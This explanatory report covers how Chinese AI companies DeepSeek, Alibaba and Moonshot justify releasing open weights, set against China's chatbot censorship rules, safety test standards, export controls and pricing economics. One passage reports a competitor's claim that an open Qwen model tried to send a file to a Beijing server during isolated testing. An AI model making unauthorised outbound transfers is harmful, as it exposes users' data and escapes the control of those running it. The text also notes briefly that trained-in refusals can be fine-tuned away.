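# What the leaders of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi say about open-sourcing their models

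## Open weights, the three companies and China's rules for chatbots

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are Chinese companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and release many of these models for anyone to download. They also run chat services in China, where the law holds them responsible for what their models generate and requires them to keep forbidden political material out of the answers. Their leaders have explained in interviews and speeches why they give models away, but they have said little about how that practice fits with censorship in China.

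### What a company publishes

A trained language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights, a description of how they fit together and some freely available software can run the model. A company that puts these files online has released open weights. Graham Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can then use the model as they like, including for cyberattacks.

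The companies usually release a model's weights with a licence and a technical paper on its design and training. They normally keep the training data private, along with much of the code used to gather and clean the data and run the training. Outside engineers can therefore run the model, study it and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), but they cannot rebuild it from scratch. They also cannot look up which texts the company removed or added before training, so if they suspect political editing, they have to infer it from the model's answers.

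The leaders call all this "open source", a looser use of the term than in software. Open-source software comes with its source code, the human-readable text needed to rebuild the program, and a licence to use, change and share it. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, extended it to AI and asked for the weights, the training code and a detailed account of the data. Most open-weight releases, Chinese or American, don't meet that standard.

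### One question, two routes

Suppose someone in Shanghai asks a company's Chinese chat app what happened in Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989. The app is a hosted service, meaning the model runs on computers that the company owns or rents. Before the question reaches the model, software can compare it with a list of forbidden terms or pass it to a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories. China's national standard for such services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), calls for this screening and for measures such as suspension against users who keep sending forbidden material.

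If the question gets through, the model may have been trained to decline it or to give the official account. Other software can check the answer as it appears and delete it. Article 14 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. The company controls all these steps and can change the lists overnight.

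Now suppose the same person downloads the weights and runs them at home with somebody else's software. No list screens the input, nothing deletes the answer, and the company receives no record. The model may still refuse to answer because of its training, since Chinese models, as Webster observes, have some political discipline built into the weights at release. But the user can rewrite the model's standing instructions or fine-tune the refusals away, and the company cannot recall or update the file. The download therefore includes the trained-in censorship (the refusals and official framings the model has learned) but not the service filter (the software around a hosted model).

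According to Webster, the most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity, well beyond a home computer. People who want to use the largest models outside the developer's control therefore mostly turn to third-party hosts, companies that run another firm's open weights, sell access and decide what to filter.

When a provider installs a model on a phone or laptop as part of a service, the 2025 national standard requires activation through official channels, a keyword library on the device to review what the model generates, and safety logs, none of which are included in a file of weights alone.

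### The companies and the people who speak for them

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, founded DeepSeek in 2023 and runs it. The company became known worldwide in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that reasons in writing before it answers. In October 2026 it reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Liang seldom speaks in public, so most of what is known about his reasons for open-sourcing DeepSeek's models comes from a handful of texts.

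Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud computing group, far older and larger than the other two companies, and it rents out computers that models run on. Its Qwen models are among the most widely used in China, and it publishes the weights of some models while keeping others closed, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Four people have spoken for this policy: Joe Tsai, the group's chairman; Eddie Wu, its chief executive; Zhou Jingren, who spoke for the models as chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud; and Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Qwen until he resigned in March 2026. Anything Lin said after resigning is the opinion of a former employee rather than of the person in charge of the models.

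Yang Zhilin, a machine-learning researcher, founded the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI with colleagues in 2023 and is its chief executive. Its chat app and its models are both called Kimi. Alibaba has been a large investor in Moonshot since 2024, so the two companies are not wholly independent examples.

### The Interim Measures

Seven government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures on 10 July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August and, despite the name, remain the main regulation for chatbots in late 2026.

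The Interim Measures apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, so a laboratory can train and test a model in-house without these duties. Under Article 22, providers include anyone who offers generation through an API, the paid connection that other firms' software uses to send requests to a hosted model. When a service from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the internet regulator to arrange "technical measures", which in practice means blocking the service.

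No article in the rules mentions weights, downloads or open-source models. The natural reading is that uploading a model file is not a generative AI service, because a provider is someone who uses a model to generate content for others. But this is an inference, and the rules do not expressly exempt open release. Even on this reading, a company that publishes weights and also runs a Chinese chat app is fully responsible for the app, and a third-party host that serves mainland users is fully responsible for its own service.

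The content duties come in Article 4. Providers and users must "uphold the Core Socialist Values", and the article rules out:

- inciting subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system;
- harming national security or the nation's image;
- separatism, terrorism, extremism and ethnic hatred;
- violence, obscenity, and false or harmful information.

The same article also covers discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so the provider cannot argue in its defence that the machine wrote it.

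Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. That description is broad enough to cover any general chatbot open to the public. Under Article 19, inspectors can require providers to explain where their training data came from and how staff labelled it. In serious cases, regulators can order a provider to suspend the service.

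The government's reasons for the rules go beyond political control. An official question-and-answer text on the Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists the problems that came with generative AI as false information, violations of personal data rights, data security, and bias and discrimination, all of which most governments would recognise as harms. It also cites a Politburo meeting at which Xi Jinping called for paying attention to general AI, creating an environment for innovation and guarding against risks. It presents the rules as a way of carrying out existing laws on cybersecurity and data, whose aims include national security. But the first duty in the Measures is the political one, and the text gives no separate argument for it beyond national security and the public interest.

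### How a model passes

The Measures set no pass marks. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set them on 29 February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). A provider that files a service should test it against this document, or hire an assessor to do so, and submit a report. If the provider does the testing itself, the people responsible, including the company's legal representative, must sign the report. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which builds on TC260-003, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the same marks.

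| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of listed risks |
| Answers to risky questions, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks |
| Answers to risky questions, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
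| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

There are 31 listed risks. Eight fall under socialist core values and repeat the prohibitions of Article 4, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. For the main test, the provider writes at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each political and discrimination risk, and updates them monthly. The assessor asks the model a random sample of these questions and counts the answers that contain none of the 31 risks.

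The questions that a model must not refuse, in the last row of the table, include ones about China's political system, image, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese politics would therefore fail. Together, the two refusal marks push a developer towards a model that discusses China in acceptable terms and declines only plainly forbidden requests.

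Both TC260 and the 2025 national standard apply the 90% mark to "model-generated content", which they define as the model's direct output before any other processing. A provider therefore cannot pass by filtering the output of a model that would otherwise fail. It has to train the model itself to comply, so a rule about services can shape the weights. Neither document requires a company to publish the same weights that it tested, so a developer could in principle use one version in its Chinese app and release another.

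TC260-003 also required anyone building a service on another company's foundation model to choose one that its developer had filed. This gave developers hoping for Chinese business customers a reason to file their open models too. The requirements of the 2025 standard do not include that clause.

It is harder to say how strictly officials apply all this. GB/T means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory. The 90% mark is one of its requirements, but the sample sizes and refusal marks are in an appendix "for reference". The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry. Alibaba Cloud helped draft both documents and DeepSeek helped draft the second, so both companies know the text well. Moonshot is not listed as a drafter of either.

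### Official policy on releasing weights

The government generally speaks favourably of open release. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster warns against reading this as unconditional support. The phrase goes back to a 2017 plan, before large language models existed, and Xi's next point was about security and control. Webster argues that the government could stop the releases and has evidently not judged them an unacceptable risk so far, but has yet to decide how to balance openness and security. He doubts it would ban them for fear of dissidents using downloaded models, since it already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach an audience.

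In the same months, the commerce ministry led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones, according to three people Reuters interviewed for the report in The Straits Times. At a roundtable in May, legal experts had proposed three tiers of rules: a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or a limit to domestic use for the most sensitive.

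The measures that followed were milder. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), a draft that would add 23 AI technologies, including large models, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The same day, in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson promised that new open-source releases of AI technology would receive automatic licences more or less as soon as the exporter declares them. The stated purpose is to support an open-source ecosystem while keeping AI under control.

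Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. One part took effect immediately. Until the revised list comes into force, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for foreign use. This plausibly covers new releases of open weights, because an open licence gives permission to everyone, including users abroad. The first reported registrations support that reading. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* reports that a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately confirmed it.

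The export draft covers nearly the opposite of what the Interim Measures cover. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites the same account as explaining that foreign customers may go on using Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps without export controls. The ministries want to supervise the transfer of the model itself, which the Interim Measures do not address. The draft would also ban the export of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

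## Liang Wenfeng's case for open source at DeepSeek

Liang has set out his reasons for open source in two interviews and, it seems, one private talk. Both interviews were with Waves, an outlet of the Chinese business publisher 36Kr. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), the first interview, appeared on 23 May 2023, the month DeepSeek got its name, and is mainly about why a hedge fund was building language models. The second, from 17 July 2024, contains Liang's best-known remarks on open source, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is a full English translation of it.

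The 2024 interview is easily mistaken for one from 2025 because many English readers first saw it after R1 had made DeepSeek famous. One version, An (2025), *Interview with Deepseek Founder*, is dated 27 January 2025 and names its author as An Yong, the Chinese name of Waves in Latin letters. There is no sign of a third interview. A Reuters profile from January 2025, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, counts two, as does The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025), published in March.

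On 20 May 2026, Liang spoke privately online for about four hours to investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. In July, a PDF presented as a transcript of the meeting spread on the Chinese internet. It reads like raw speech-recognition output, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it.

There are reasons to trust the gist of the leaked remarks. A month before the leak, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang had repeatedly stressed to investors in May that he was pursuing artificial general intelligence. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang was reportedly so furious about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which he would be unlikely to do over a forgery. Individual words and figures are less reliable. For example, an investor asks about catching up with "MILES" and reaching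 "Office" level, most likely meaning the Anthropic models Mythos and Opus, but Momentum Works, which translated the questions and answers, took "MILES" for a piece of DeepSeek's own training software.

### The 2024 argument: the team is the moat

In 2023 Liang offered little argument for open source. He planned to publish most of DeepSeek's results so that even a small app could use large models cheaply and a few companies would not monopolise them. He told Yu that he probably couldn't find any commercial reason for the research.

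By July 2024 DeepSeek had more to lose. Its V2 model had started a price war in China, and the company had published the model's design. That design included multi-head latent attention, which cut one large use of memory to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. The interviewer asked Liang what would protect a business that invents things and then gives them away.

Liang replied that secrecy wouldn't protect DeepSeek for long either. He argued that a closed company's advantage is temporary when a technology is this disruptive, and that even OpenAI had failed to stop others from catching up. He saw the lasting advantage in the team, whose members build up know-how through their work and can come up with the next thing. So in his view, open-sourcing models and publishing papers "do not cost us anything". He said they also help the company, because researchers find it rewarding when others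 follow their work, and the respect it earns helps it attract talent. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one".

Liang also said elsewhere in the interview that technology has no secrets but that copying takes time and money. This supports his case, since a rival who reads DeepSeek's paper still has months of work ahead. But it also weakens the case, because a rival without the paper has even more to do, and a company can sell its lead for as long as it lasts. DeepSeek lost little by publishing in 2024, partly because High-Flyer was funding it and Liang didn't regard selling cloud services as a main goal. A company that depended on its lead for income would have to reconsider whether publishing was worthwhile.

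The rest of Liang's 2024 case concerned China. He said Chinese firms had spent thirty years waiting for Western engineers to improve computing and then making money from the applications. He wanted China to become "a contributor instead of freeriding", and thought the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation. He believed the American chipmaker Nvidia owed its lead to a community of firms and researchers who could see the next generation of technology coming. Chinese chipmakers lacked such a community and worked from second-hand information. Published papers could supply some of what they lacked, but Liang also hoped other companies would build products on DeepSeek's models, which required access to the models themselves.

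Liang said DeepSeek would not follow OpenAI and the French company Mistral, which had moved to closed models: "We will not change to closed source." He said a strong technical ecosystem mattered more.

### The 2026 argument: whoever wants less wins

According to the transcript, Liang began by telling investors that DeepSeek started from goodwill towards the world and a wish to make something useful. He said the company has never written this vision down, but that the vision holds the staff together and "itself requires open source". He contrasted DeepSeek with another company, whose name the transcript masks with asterisks, and said that company's openness seemed forced to him.

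He then gave a commercial reason, which he admitted sounded contradictory. An ordinary software company may have a market of a few billion dollars a year, and giving the product away can destroy most of it. But AI, he said, might end up accounting for 10% of world GDP. No company could keep a market that large to itself, because others would find ways to stop it, so a company that wants to succeed should limit its own share from the start. Liang calls this restraint. Open source is one form of it, and DeepSeek's decision not to fight for the many users who arrived after R1 came out was another.

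Liang explained the logic as a kind of auction. A company that aims for 5% of world GDP will lose to one that is content with 1%, which will in turn lose to one that is content with 0.1%. Aiming for a large share attracts challengers even before anyone has made any money. But a company that takes too little goes under, which sets a floor.

Liang also thinks restraint makes DeepSeek more likely to build AGI. Staff take pride in making something people can afford, and they cheered in the internal chat when the company cut one model's price to a quarter of what it had been. Other firms have less reason to treat DeepSeek as an enemy. Passing up side businesses also leaves the company more attention for research.

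The auction explains low prices better than it explains open weights, since a company could keep its model closed and still charge very little. Open weights may be the "mechanism" that Liang says a company needs to limit its own gains. Once the weights are public, other hosts can undercut DeepSeek if it raises its prices very far.

The auction also assumes that the competing models are much alike. Liang expects them to differ eventually only in cost, timing and user experience, but investors did not see them as so alike in October 2026. In *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*, 孔 (2026) put the expected value of Anthropic, which keeps its weights closed, at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion when it lists on the stock market. DeepSeek's value was about 500 billion yuan, or $74 billion.

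Liang's main evidence is DeepSeek's own rise. He told the investors that the company had started with little money, few chips and ordinary people, so only restraint could explain its success. But High-Flyer's head start in chips explains a good deal of that success. The 2023 article by 于 had listed High-Flyer among at most five companies in China with more than 10,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run large models.

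### Can another host undercut DeepSeek?

Nobody has to pay DeepSeek to run a model whose weights are free. Liang says the released and hosted models are the same, which would mean DeepSeek can't attract customers with a better private version. He argues that it can still attract them because other hosts can't match its price.

DeepSeek sets its API prices so that new equipment earns back its purchase price in ten months. If the equipment lasts five years, it brings in six times what it cost. Liang calls this a sixfold profit, though it is technically revenue.

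If DeepSeek's hardware cost for some amount of work is 1, its price is 6. Liang suggests that a third-party host might have costs of 20 for the same work, because DeepSeek has tuned its systems much more thoroughly. That host would lose 14 by matching DeepSeek's price. If DeepSeek charged 100, the host could charge 50, make 30 and take DeepSeek's customers. Open source therefore doesn't hurt DeepSeek's revenue as long as the company is satisfied with charging 6.

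This argument depends on the figure of 20. In the same talk, Liang said Alibaba's or Tencent's costs were only "several times" DeepSeek's. If that means four times, either company could charge 5, undercut DeepSeek and still cover its hardware costs.

The calculation leaves out a lot:

- Electricity, staff, storage and idle hours all have to come out of the 6, as does the research that produced the model, which a third-party host gets for nothing.
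- Prices would have to hold for five years, although DeepSeek itself keeps cutting them. Liang also gives Huawei's chips three years at most, which brings the 6 down to 3.6.
- A large company can host at a loss to win customers. Liang said in 2024 that the price war had ended in just this sort of subsidy.
- Customers who run the weights on their own machines pay DeepSeek nothing, as ChinaTalk points out. Alibaba can at least hope to rent such customers its computers.

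By Liang's numbers, DeepSeek could charge up to 20 before a host with costs of 20 undercut it, so competition from other hosts isn't what keeps its price at 6. He told the investors that demand hardly changes in this range, so doubling the price would nearly double revenue. So by his own account, DeepSeek is choosing to earn less than it could.

### What DeepSeek's own figures show

In February 2025 DeepSeek put one day's revenue at $562,027 and its profit at 545% of cost. This implies costs of about $87,000 and revenue of almost 6.5 times costs, close to Liang's later figure. DeepSeek described the revenue as theoretical, though ChinaTalk treats it as money the company earned. DeepSeek priced every token (the word fragment by which hosts bill) at R1's full rate, although its chat app was free, its V3 model was cheaper and it discounted night-time use. The only cost it counted was GPU rental,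 at $2 an hour for each GPU.

On 20 October 2026, DeepSeek said that its V4.1 Flash model brings in $38 per GPU per hour at off-peak prices, which are half the peak prices (刘, 2026, *一张卡每小时收入38美元！DeepSeek开源推理框架并披露账本*). *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*, by 龙, notes that renting a top GPU outside China costs $2 to $4 an hour. DeepSeek's revenue is therefore roughly 10 to 19 times the rent. A host that rented at those rates and matched DeepSeek's off-peak price would lose money if its costs were 20 times DeepSeek's, as Liang said, but would make a profit if they were eight times as high.

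Small hosts seem to have struggled. APPSO's *DeepSeek把自家“印钞机”开源了，这才是真的OpenAI* (2026) describes some whose sales didn't cover their electricity bills and who secretly switched customers to cheaper models, though it gives no figures.

Scale is part of the problem. DeepSeek says that a single cluster of its machines handles 155 trillion tokens a day. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, gives off-peak prices per million tokens of $0.003 for input the system has already stored, $0.15 for new input and $0.60 for output. An investment researcher known as Zephyr, whose estimates 龙 reports, assumed that 97% of tokens are stored input, 2% new input and 1% output. With that mix, the cluster would take in about $1.8 million a day, which at $38 per GPU per hour implies about 2,000 GPUs. DeepSeek (2026) named the same cluster size in September, when it invited outsiders who wanted to host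 V4.1 Flash on a large scale to get in touch.

In October the company also released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models. Cui Tianyi, who heads the company's DeepSeek Harness product, wrote that the aim was for companies everywhere to run DeepSeek's models and make money from them. 刘 cautions that other hosts still have to build their own storage for reusable input and their own load balancing, but Zephyr thinks even second-tier hosts could now earn gross margins above 90%.

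If that is roughly right, Liang's claim that other hosts can't make a profit at DeepSeek's prices no longer holds, and DeepSeek is partly responsible. He might not mind, since he also said in May that the market was big enough for everyone and that his only worry was that others would run the models badly or at too high a cost. He made the pricing argument to reassure investors and had other reasons for publishing the models.

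The API business is growing in any case. 孔 reports that DeepSeek's annualised revenue doubled to $1 billion in about three months. Liang had told the investors that revenue of $1 billion could cover all the company's expenses, including research.

### From "will not" to "probably"

In 2024 Liang said without qualification that "we will not go closed-source" (我们不会闭源). But in the transcript he says he thinks DeepSeek will keep open-sourcing, and that its strongest model will 可能 be open too, a word that can mean anything from "may" to "probably". The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* uses "likely".

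One word in an unconfirmed transcript is weak evidence, especially when Liang uses that word all the time, even about things he seems sure of. He also says in the talk that open source can last and that DeepSeek intends to continue with it.

More importantly, Liang's reasons have changed. In 2024 he refused to close the models because he wanted an ecosystem. In 2026 he says he can't see any benefit in closing them, and that open source doesn't conflict with selling access as long as the company settles for its sixfold return. But a benefit might appear if DeepSeek had a model so far ahead that customers would pay a hundred times its running cost. By his own arithmetic, DeepSeek would then do better to keep the model closed, and restraint would be the only reason to open it.

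So far DeepSeek has kept its word. It published the weights of V4.1 Flash, which it says beats its previous flagship, V4 Pro, under the permissive MIT licence. Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will also publish the code for running future models. When it announced V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek mentioned that V4.1 Pro was still to come. The terms of that release will be a better test of what Liang said about the strongest model.

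The decision to open-source DeepSeek's models is no longer Liang's alone, since China's draft export rules cover large models. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) think the alarm about the draft is overblown because open-source releases are promised automatic licences. They add that many geopolitics specialists take the draft more seriously, as a framework Beijing could later use to regulate the industry.

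### Outside money and a stock market listing

Liang used to avoid outside investors. In 2023 he said that venture capitalists wanted quick products and a way to cash out, which didn't suit a company that put research first. In 2024 he said that the problem was the American ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Nover, in *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Liang was hesitant to take money that might change DeepSeek's policy of free, open models.

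Liang accepted outside investment in 2026, and the first outside round raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Guiji Guancha Pro (2026) lists 20 billion from Liang himself, 10 billion from Tencent, 5 billion from CATL and 1 billion from a state AI investment fund. The October round was about twice as large, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that powerful state-backed institutions took part. 孔 reports that DeepSeek plans to apply for a Shanghai listing by the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027.

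The money supports one part of Liang's case for openness, which in 2024 was that the team was DeepSeek's moat, so the company could safely publish everything else. Liang told the investors that a stable team was the company's only core interest, and that the stock options staff received with the first round had greatly reduced the danger of people leaving.

An investor asked Liang how he would balance pure research against the demands of public shareholders. "I now think we can do both," Liang answered, in Momentum Works' translation. He expected a few hundred million dollars from business customers that year. He said that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling API access, which would be enough to support a listed company.

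This is a good answer to the question of whether DeepSeek can survive on the stock market, but it doesn't explain why shareholders should accept a price of 6 when Liang believes the company could charge 12 and lose hardly any business. Investors in the October round paid about 70 times annualised revenue, so they must be counting on much larger profits later. Liang also expects larger profits, but he expects them to come from AGI and thinks planning how to collect them now is a waste of time.

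Liang can probably keep DeepSeek's models open for now. He supplied 40% of the first funding round himself, which Jiang says cemented his control of the company, and he said he had picked investors whose interests matched DeepSeek's. One of them, Tencent, builds DeepSeek's models into its own coding tools and benefits from the weights being free. After a listing, he won't be able to choose the shareholders, since anyone can buy the shares.

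## Why Alibaba and Moonshot say they release Qwen and Kimi

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has a plainer commercial reason for open-sourcing models than Liang. People who build on a free model need computers to run it, and Alibaba rents out computers.

### Free models and rented computers

Tsai said in Singapore in March 2025 that open source would multiply the uses of AI, because small businesses and individuals could build things that the largest technology companies hadn't imagined. Alibaba (2025) also reported his view that the real contest was between open and closed models, not between countries. The company had recently announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten.

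In Dubai in February 2026, Joe Tsai said Alibaba makes money because "people are training, developing and running inference for their models on our infrastructure" (inference means running a trained model). In Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), he contrasts "full-stack" companies such as Alibaba and Google, which have data centres and applications as well as models, with firms that only make models and struggle to earn money from the ones they publish.

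At the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026, Joe Tsai said that Alibaba can't charge for a downloaded Qwen model, but that the model's users "could also buy compute from us", according to Alibaba's transcript, *Joe Tsai on the Future of AI* (2026). He thinks many will, because Alibaba develops its data centres and its models together and can run the models efficiently. For example, a start-up might download Qwen because it's free to try, build a product on it, and need more computing power as the product gains users. Alibaba earns money only if the start-up rents that computing power from Alibaba, rather than running the model on Amazon's machines or buying its own hardware.

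Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 34% in the quarter to September 2025, and its AI revenue at least doubled year on year for the ninth quarter in a row. By the March quarter of 2026, AI products brought in 30% of the cloud division's revenue from outside customers, and Tsai expected the share to pass 50% within a year.

But the figures could look much the same even if open models had brought Alibaba almost no customers. Demand for AI computing rose almost everywhere in these years, and Alibaba's cloud also sells access to closed Qwen models and hosts other developers' models, including DeepSeek's. Testing Tsai's claim would require knowing how many paying customers started with a downloaded Qwen model and how much they spend, which the published growth rates don't show.

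Tsai had often heard European buyers talk about "sovereignty", which he took to mean they worried that a foreign government might cut off their access to AI and that their data might leak. In Paris, he also argued that a downloaded model solves both problems because it runs in the customer's own data centre and has no further connection to Alibaba. When the interviewer asked how Europeans could trust China not to cut them off, he answered "You can't", and advised them to rely on two sources instead of one.

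Tsai is right that Alibaba can't switch off a downloaded file. His point about data is weaker when the model works as an agent, using tools and the internet by itself. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports a claim by Cohere, an AI company that sells competing models, that the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a file to a Beijing server when Cohere tested it in an isolated environment. Customers who run such a model on their own machines still need to control what it can connect to.

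### The Android of AI

Zhou Jingren gave the Chinese outlet LatePost a fuller explanation in April 2025. Pandaily published an English version of the interview, *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, which describes him as the main decision-maker on Alibaba's open models. Zhou expects models to become a basic input for business, as computing and data already are, and thinks they will spread faster if they are free. He also thinks outsiders improve them, because researchers around the world contribute ideas and companies can try a free model without hesitation and report what works.

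LatePost asked whether Alibaba risked losing the chance to sell closed models. Zhou replied that not open-sourcing was the greater risk, because open technology at least catches up with closed technology and often develops faster. He cited Google's phone operating system Android and the data-processing software Spark as examples.

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, also used the Android comparison at the company's cloud conference in September 2025. He predicted that large models would become the next operating system, the layer on which other software runs, and said Alibaba wanted Qwen to be the Android of the AI era. He expected open models to create more value than closed ones and to be used for more purposes.

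Android is a good comparison, perhaps better than Wu intended, because Google gives away the core of the system, keeps its app store and many of its own apps proprietary, and earns its money from those and from advertising. Spark fits less well. Programmers from many companies wrote its code, and the project could add each good change to the shared version. There is no equally simple way to combine thousands of fine-tuned copies of Qwen into a better Qwen. Alibaba can learn from what people do with their copies, but it has to pay for the next training run itself.

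Alibaba's Qwen models have gained a following. Zhou's team counted 300 million downloads and more than 100,000 derivative models in April 2025, and by February 2026 Alibaba claimed over a billion downloads and 200,000 derivatives. Download counts include repeat downloads by automated systems, so the number of users is much smaller.

### A model for students

Lin Junyang gave a less strategic explanation at a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, two months before he resigned. He said that a lot of things had come together by chance. His talk appears in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

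The Qwen team released its first open model on 3 August 2023. It also had a 1.8-billion-parameter model for internal experiments, because running every experiment on the 7-billion-parameter one would have taken too many resources. A junior colleague suggested publishing the small model too. Lin couldn't see why, since it was almost unusable. The colleague explained that many master's and PhD students didn't have the computing power to experiment on the larger model, and that a lot of them could finally graduate on time if they had the small one.

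Other requests followed. Phone makers found the 7-billion-parameter model too large and the 1.8-billion-parameter one too small, so the team made one in between. Korean developers told Lin that Qwen didn't understand any Korean, and friends in Pakistan kept asking for Urdu support. Qwen3 eventually covered 119 languages and dialects.

Zhou had told LatePost that open-sourcing followed a consistent logic, not a whim. He and Lin may both be right, since Zhou was talking about company policy and Lin mostly about which models to release. Lin also said that much of his team's work was closely tied to Alibaba Cloud's customers. Still, his account suggests that the business case better explains why Alibaba kept paying for so many releases than how each one came about.

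### The Qwen models Alibaba keeps closed

The arguments of Tsai, Zhou and Wu apply to large models as well as small ones. But Alibaba has usually sold its largest models only through its cloud API, as Nathan Lambert notes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. It has done so since at least Qwen2.5-Max.

| Model | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | Open |
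| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8, 2.4 trillion parameters | Announced July 2026 | Open release promised |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | Open |
| Qwen4-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | November 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | Open |

Lambert took the promise to open the largest Qwen3.8 model as a sign that Chinese companies were committing further to openness. Four months later, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights. Stan presents this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, which is fair if the comparison is with the largest Qwen3 model of April 2025 or the promise about Qwen3.8. But the earlier Max models were closed too.

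Alibaba doesn't seem to have explained the decision publicly. Size is an unlikely reason, since Qwen4-Max is no larger than the model Alibaba had promised to open in July. Alibaba also had no clear lead to protect. Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on one coding test, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2, but only 48.5 on another, Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2.

Alibaba's most likely reason for releasing Qwen models is money. Anyone who wants Qwen4-Max has to use it through Alibaba, whose API costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, while smaller free models keep developers interested. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported on launch day that small and medium-sized Qwen4 models would follow as open source. Alibaba had released the weights of one of them, a model for local use, by 4 December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B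 with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

This is a sensible way to run a cloud business and fits Tsai's argument well enough, but it is harder to reconcile with what Zhou and Wu said. If open models catch up with closed ones and create more value, Alibaba should gain little by keeping its best model closed.

### Yang Zhilin before and after Kimi K2

In February 2024, when Kimi was still closed, Moonshot's Yang Zhilin argued against the kind of open release the company now makes. He told Tencent News that open models were behind closed ones and that he saw no sign of this changing. He said anyone could contribute to older open-source projects, but only a few organisations train open models, and outsiders often lack the computing power to test their ideas. He therefore expected talent and money to gather around closed models. He thought it would most likely be unreasonable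 for a company with a leading model to publish it, but that companies that were behind might publish theirs, since those models were worth little anyway.

Yang saw another drawback to open-sourcing in a second interview that month, published in English as ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. He believed that AI companies would eventually improve their products mainly by learning from their users. The image generator Midjourney was already doing this, he said, while the users of Stable Diffusion, an open rival, were too scattered. Open-sourcing Kimi would create the same problem, because people who run it on someone else's computers don't send Moonshot any data.

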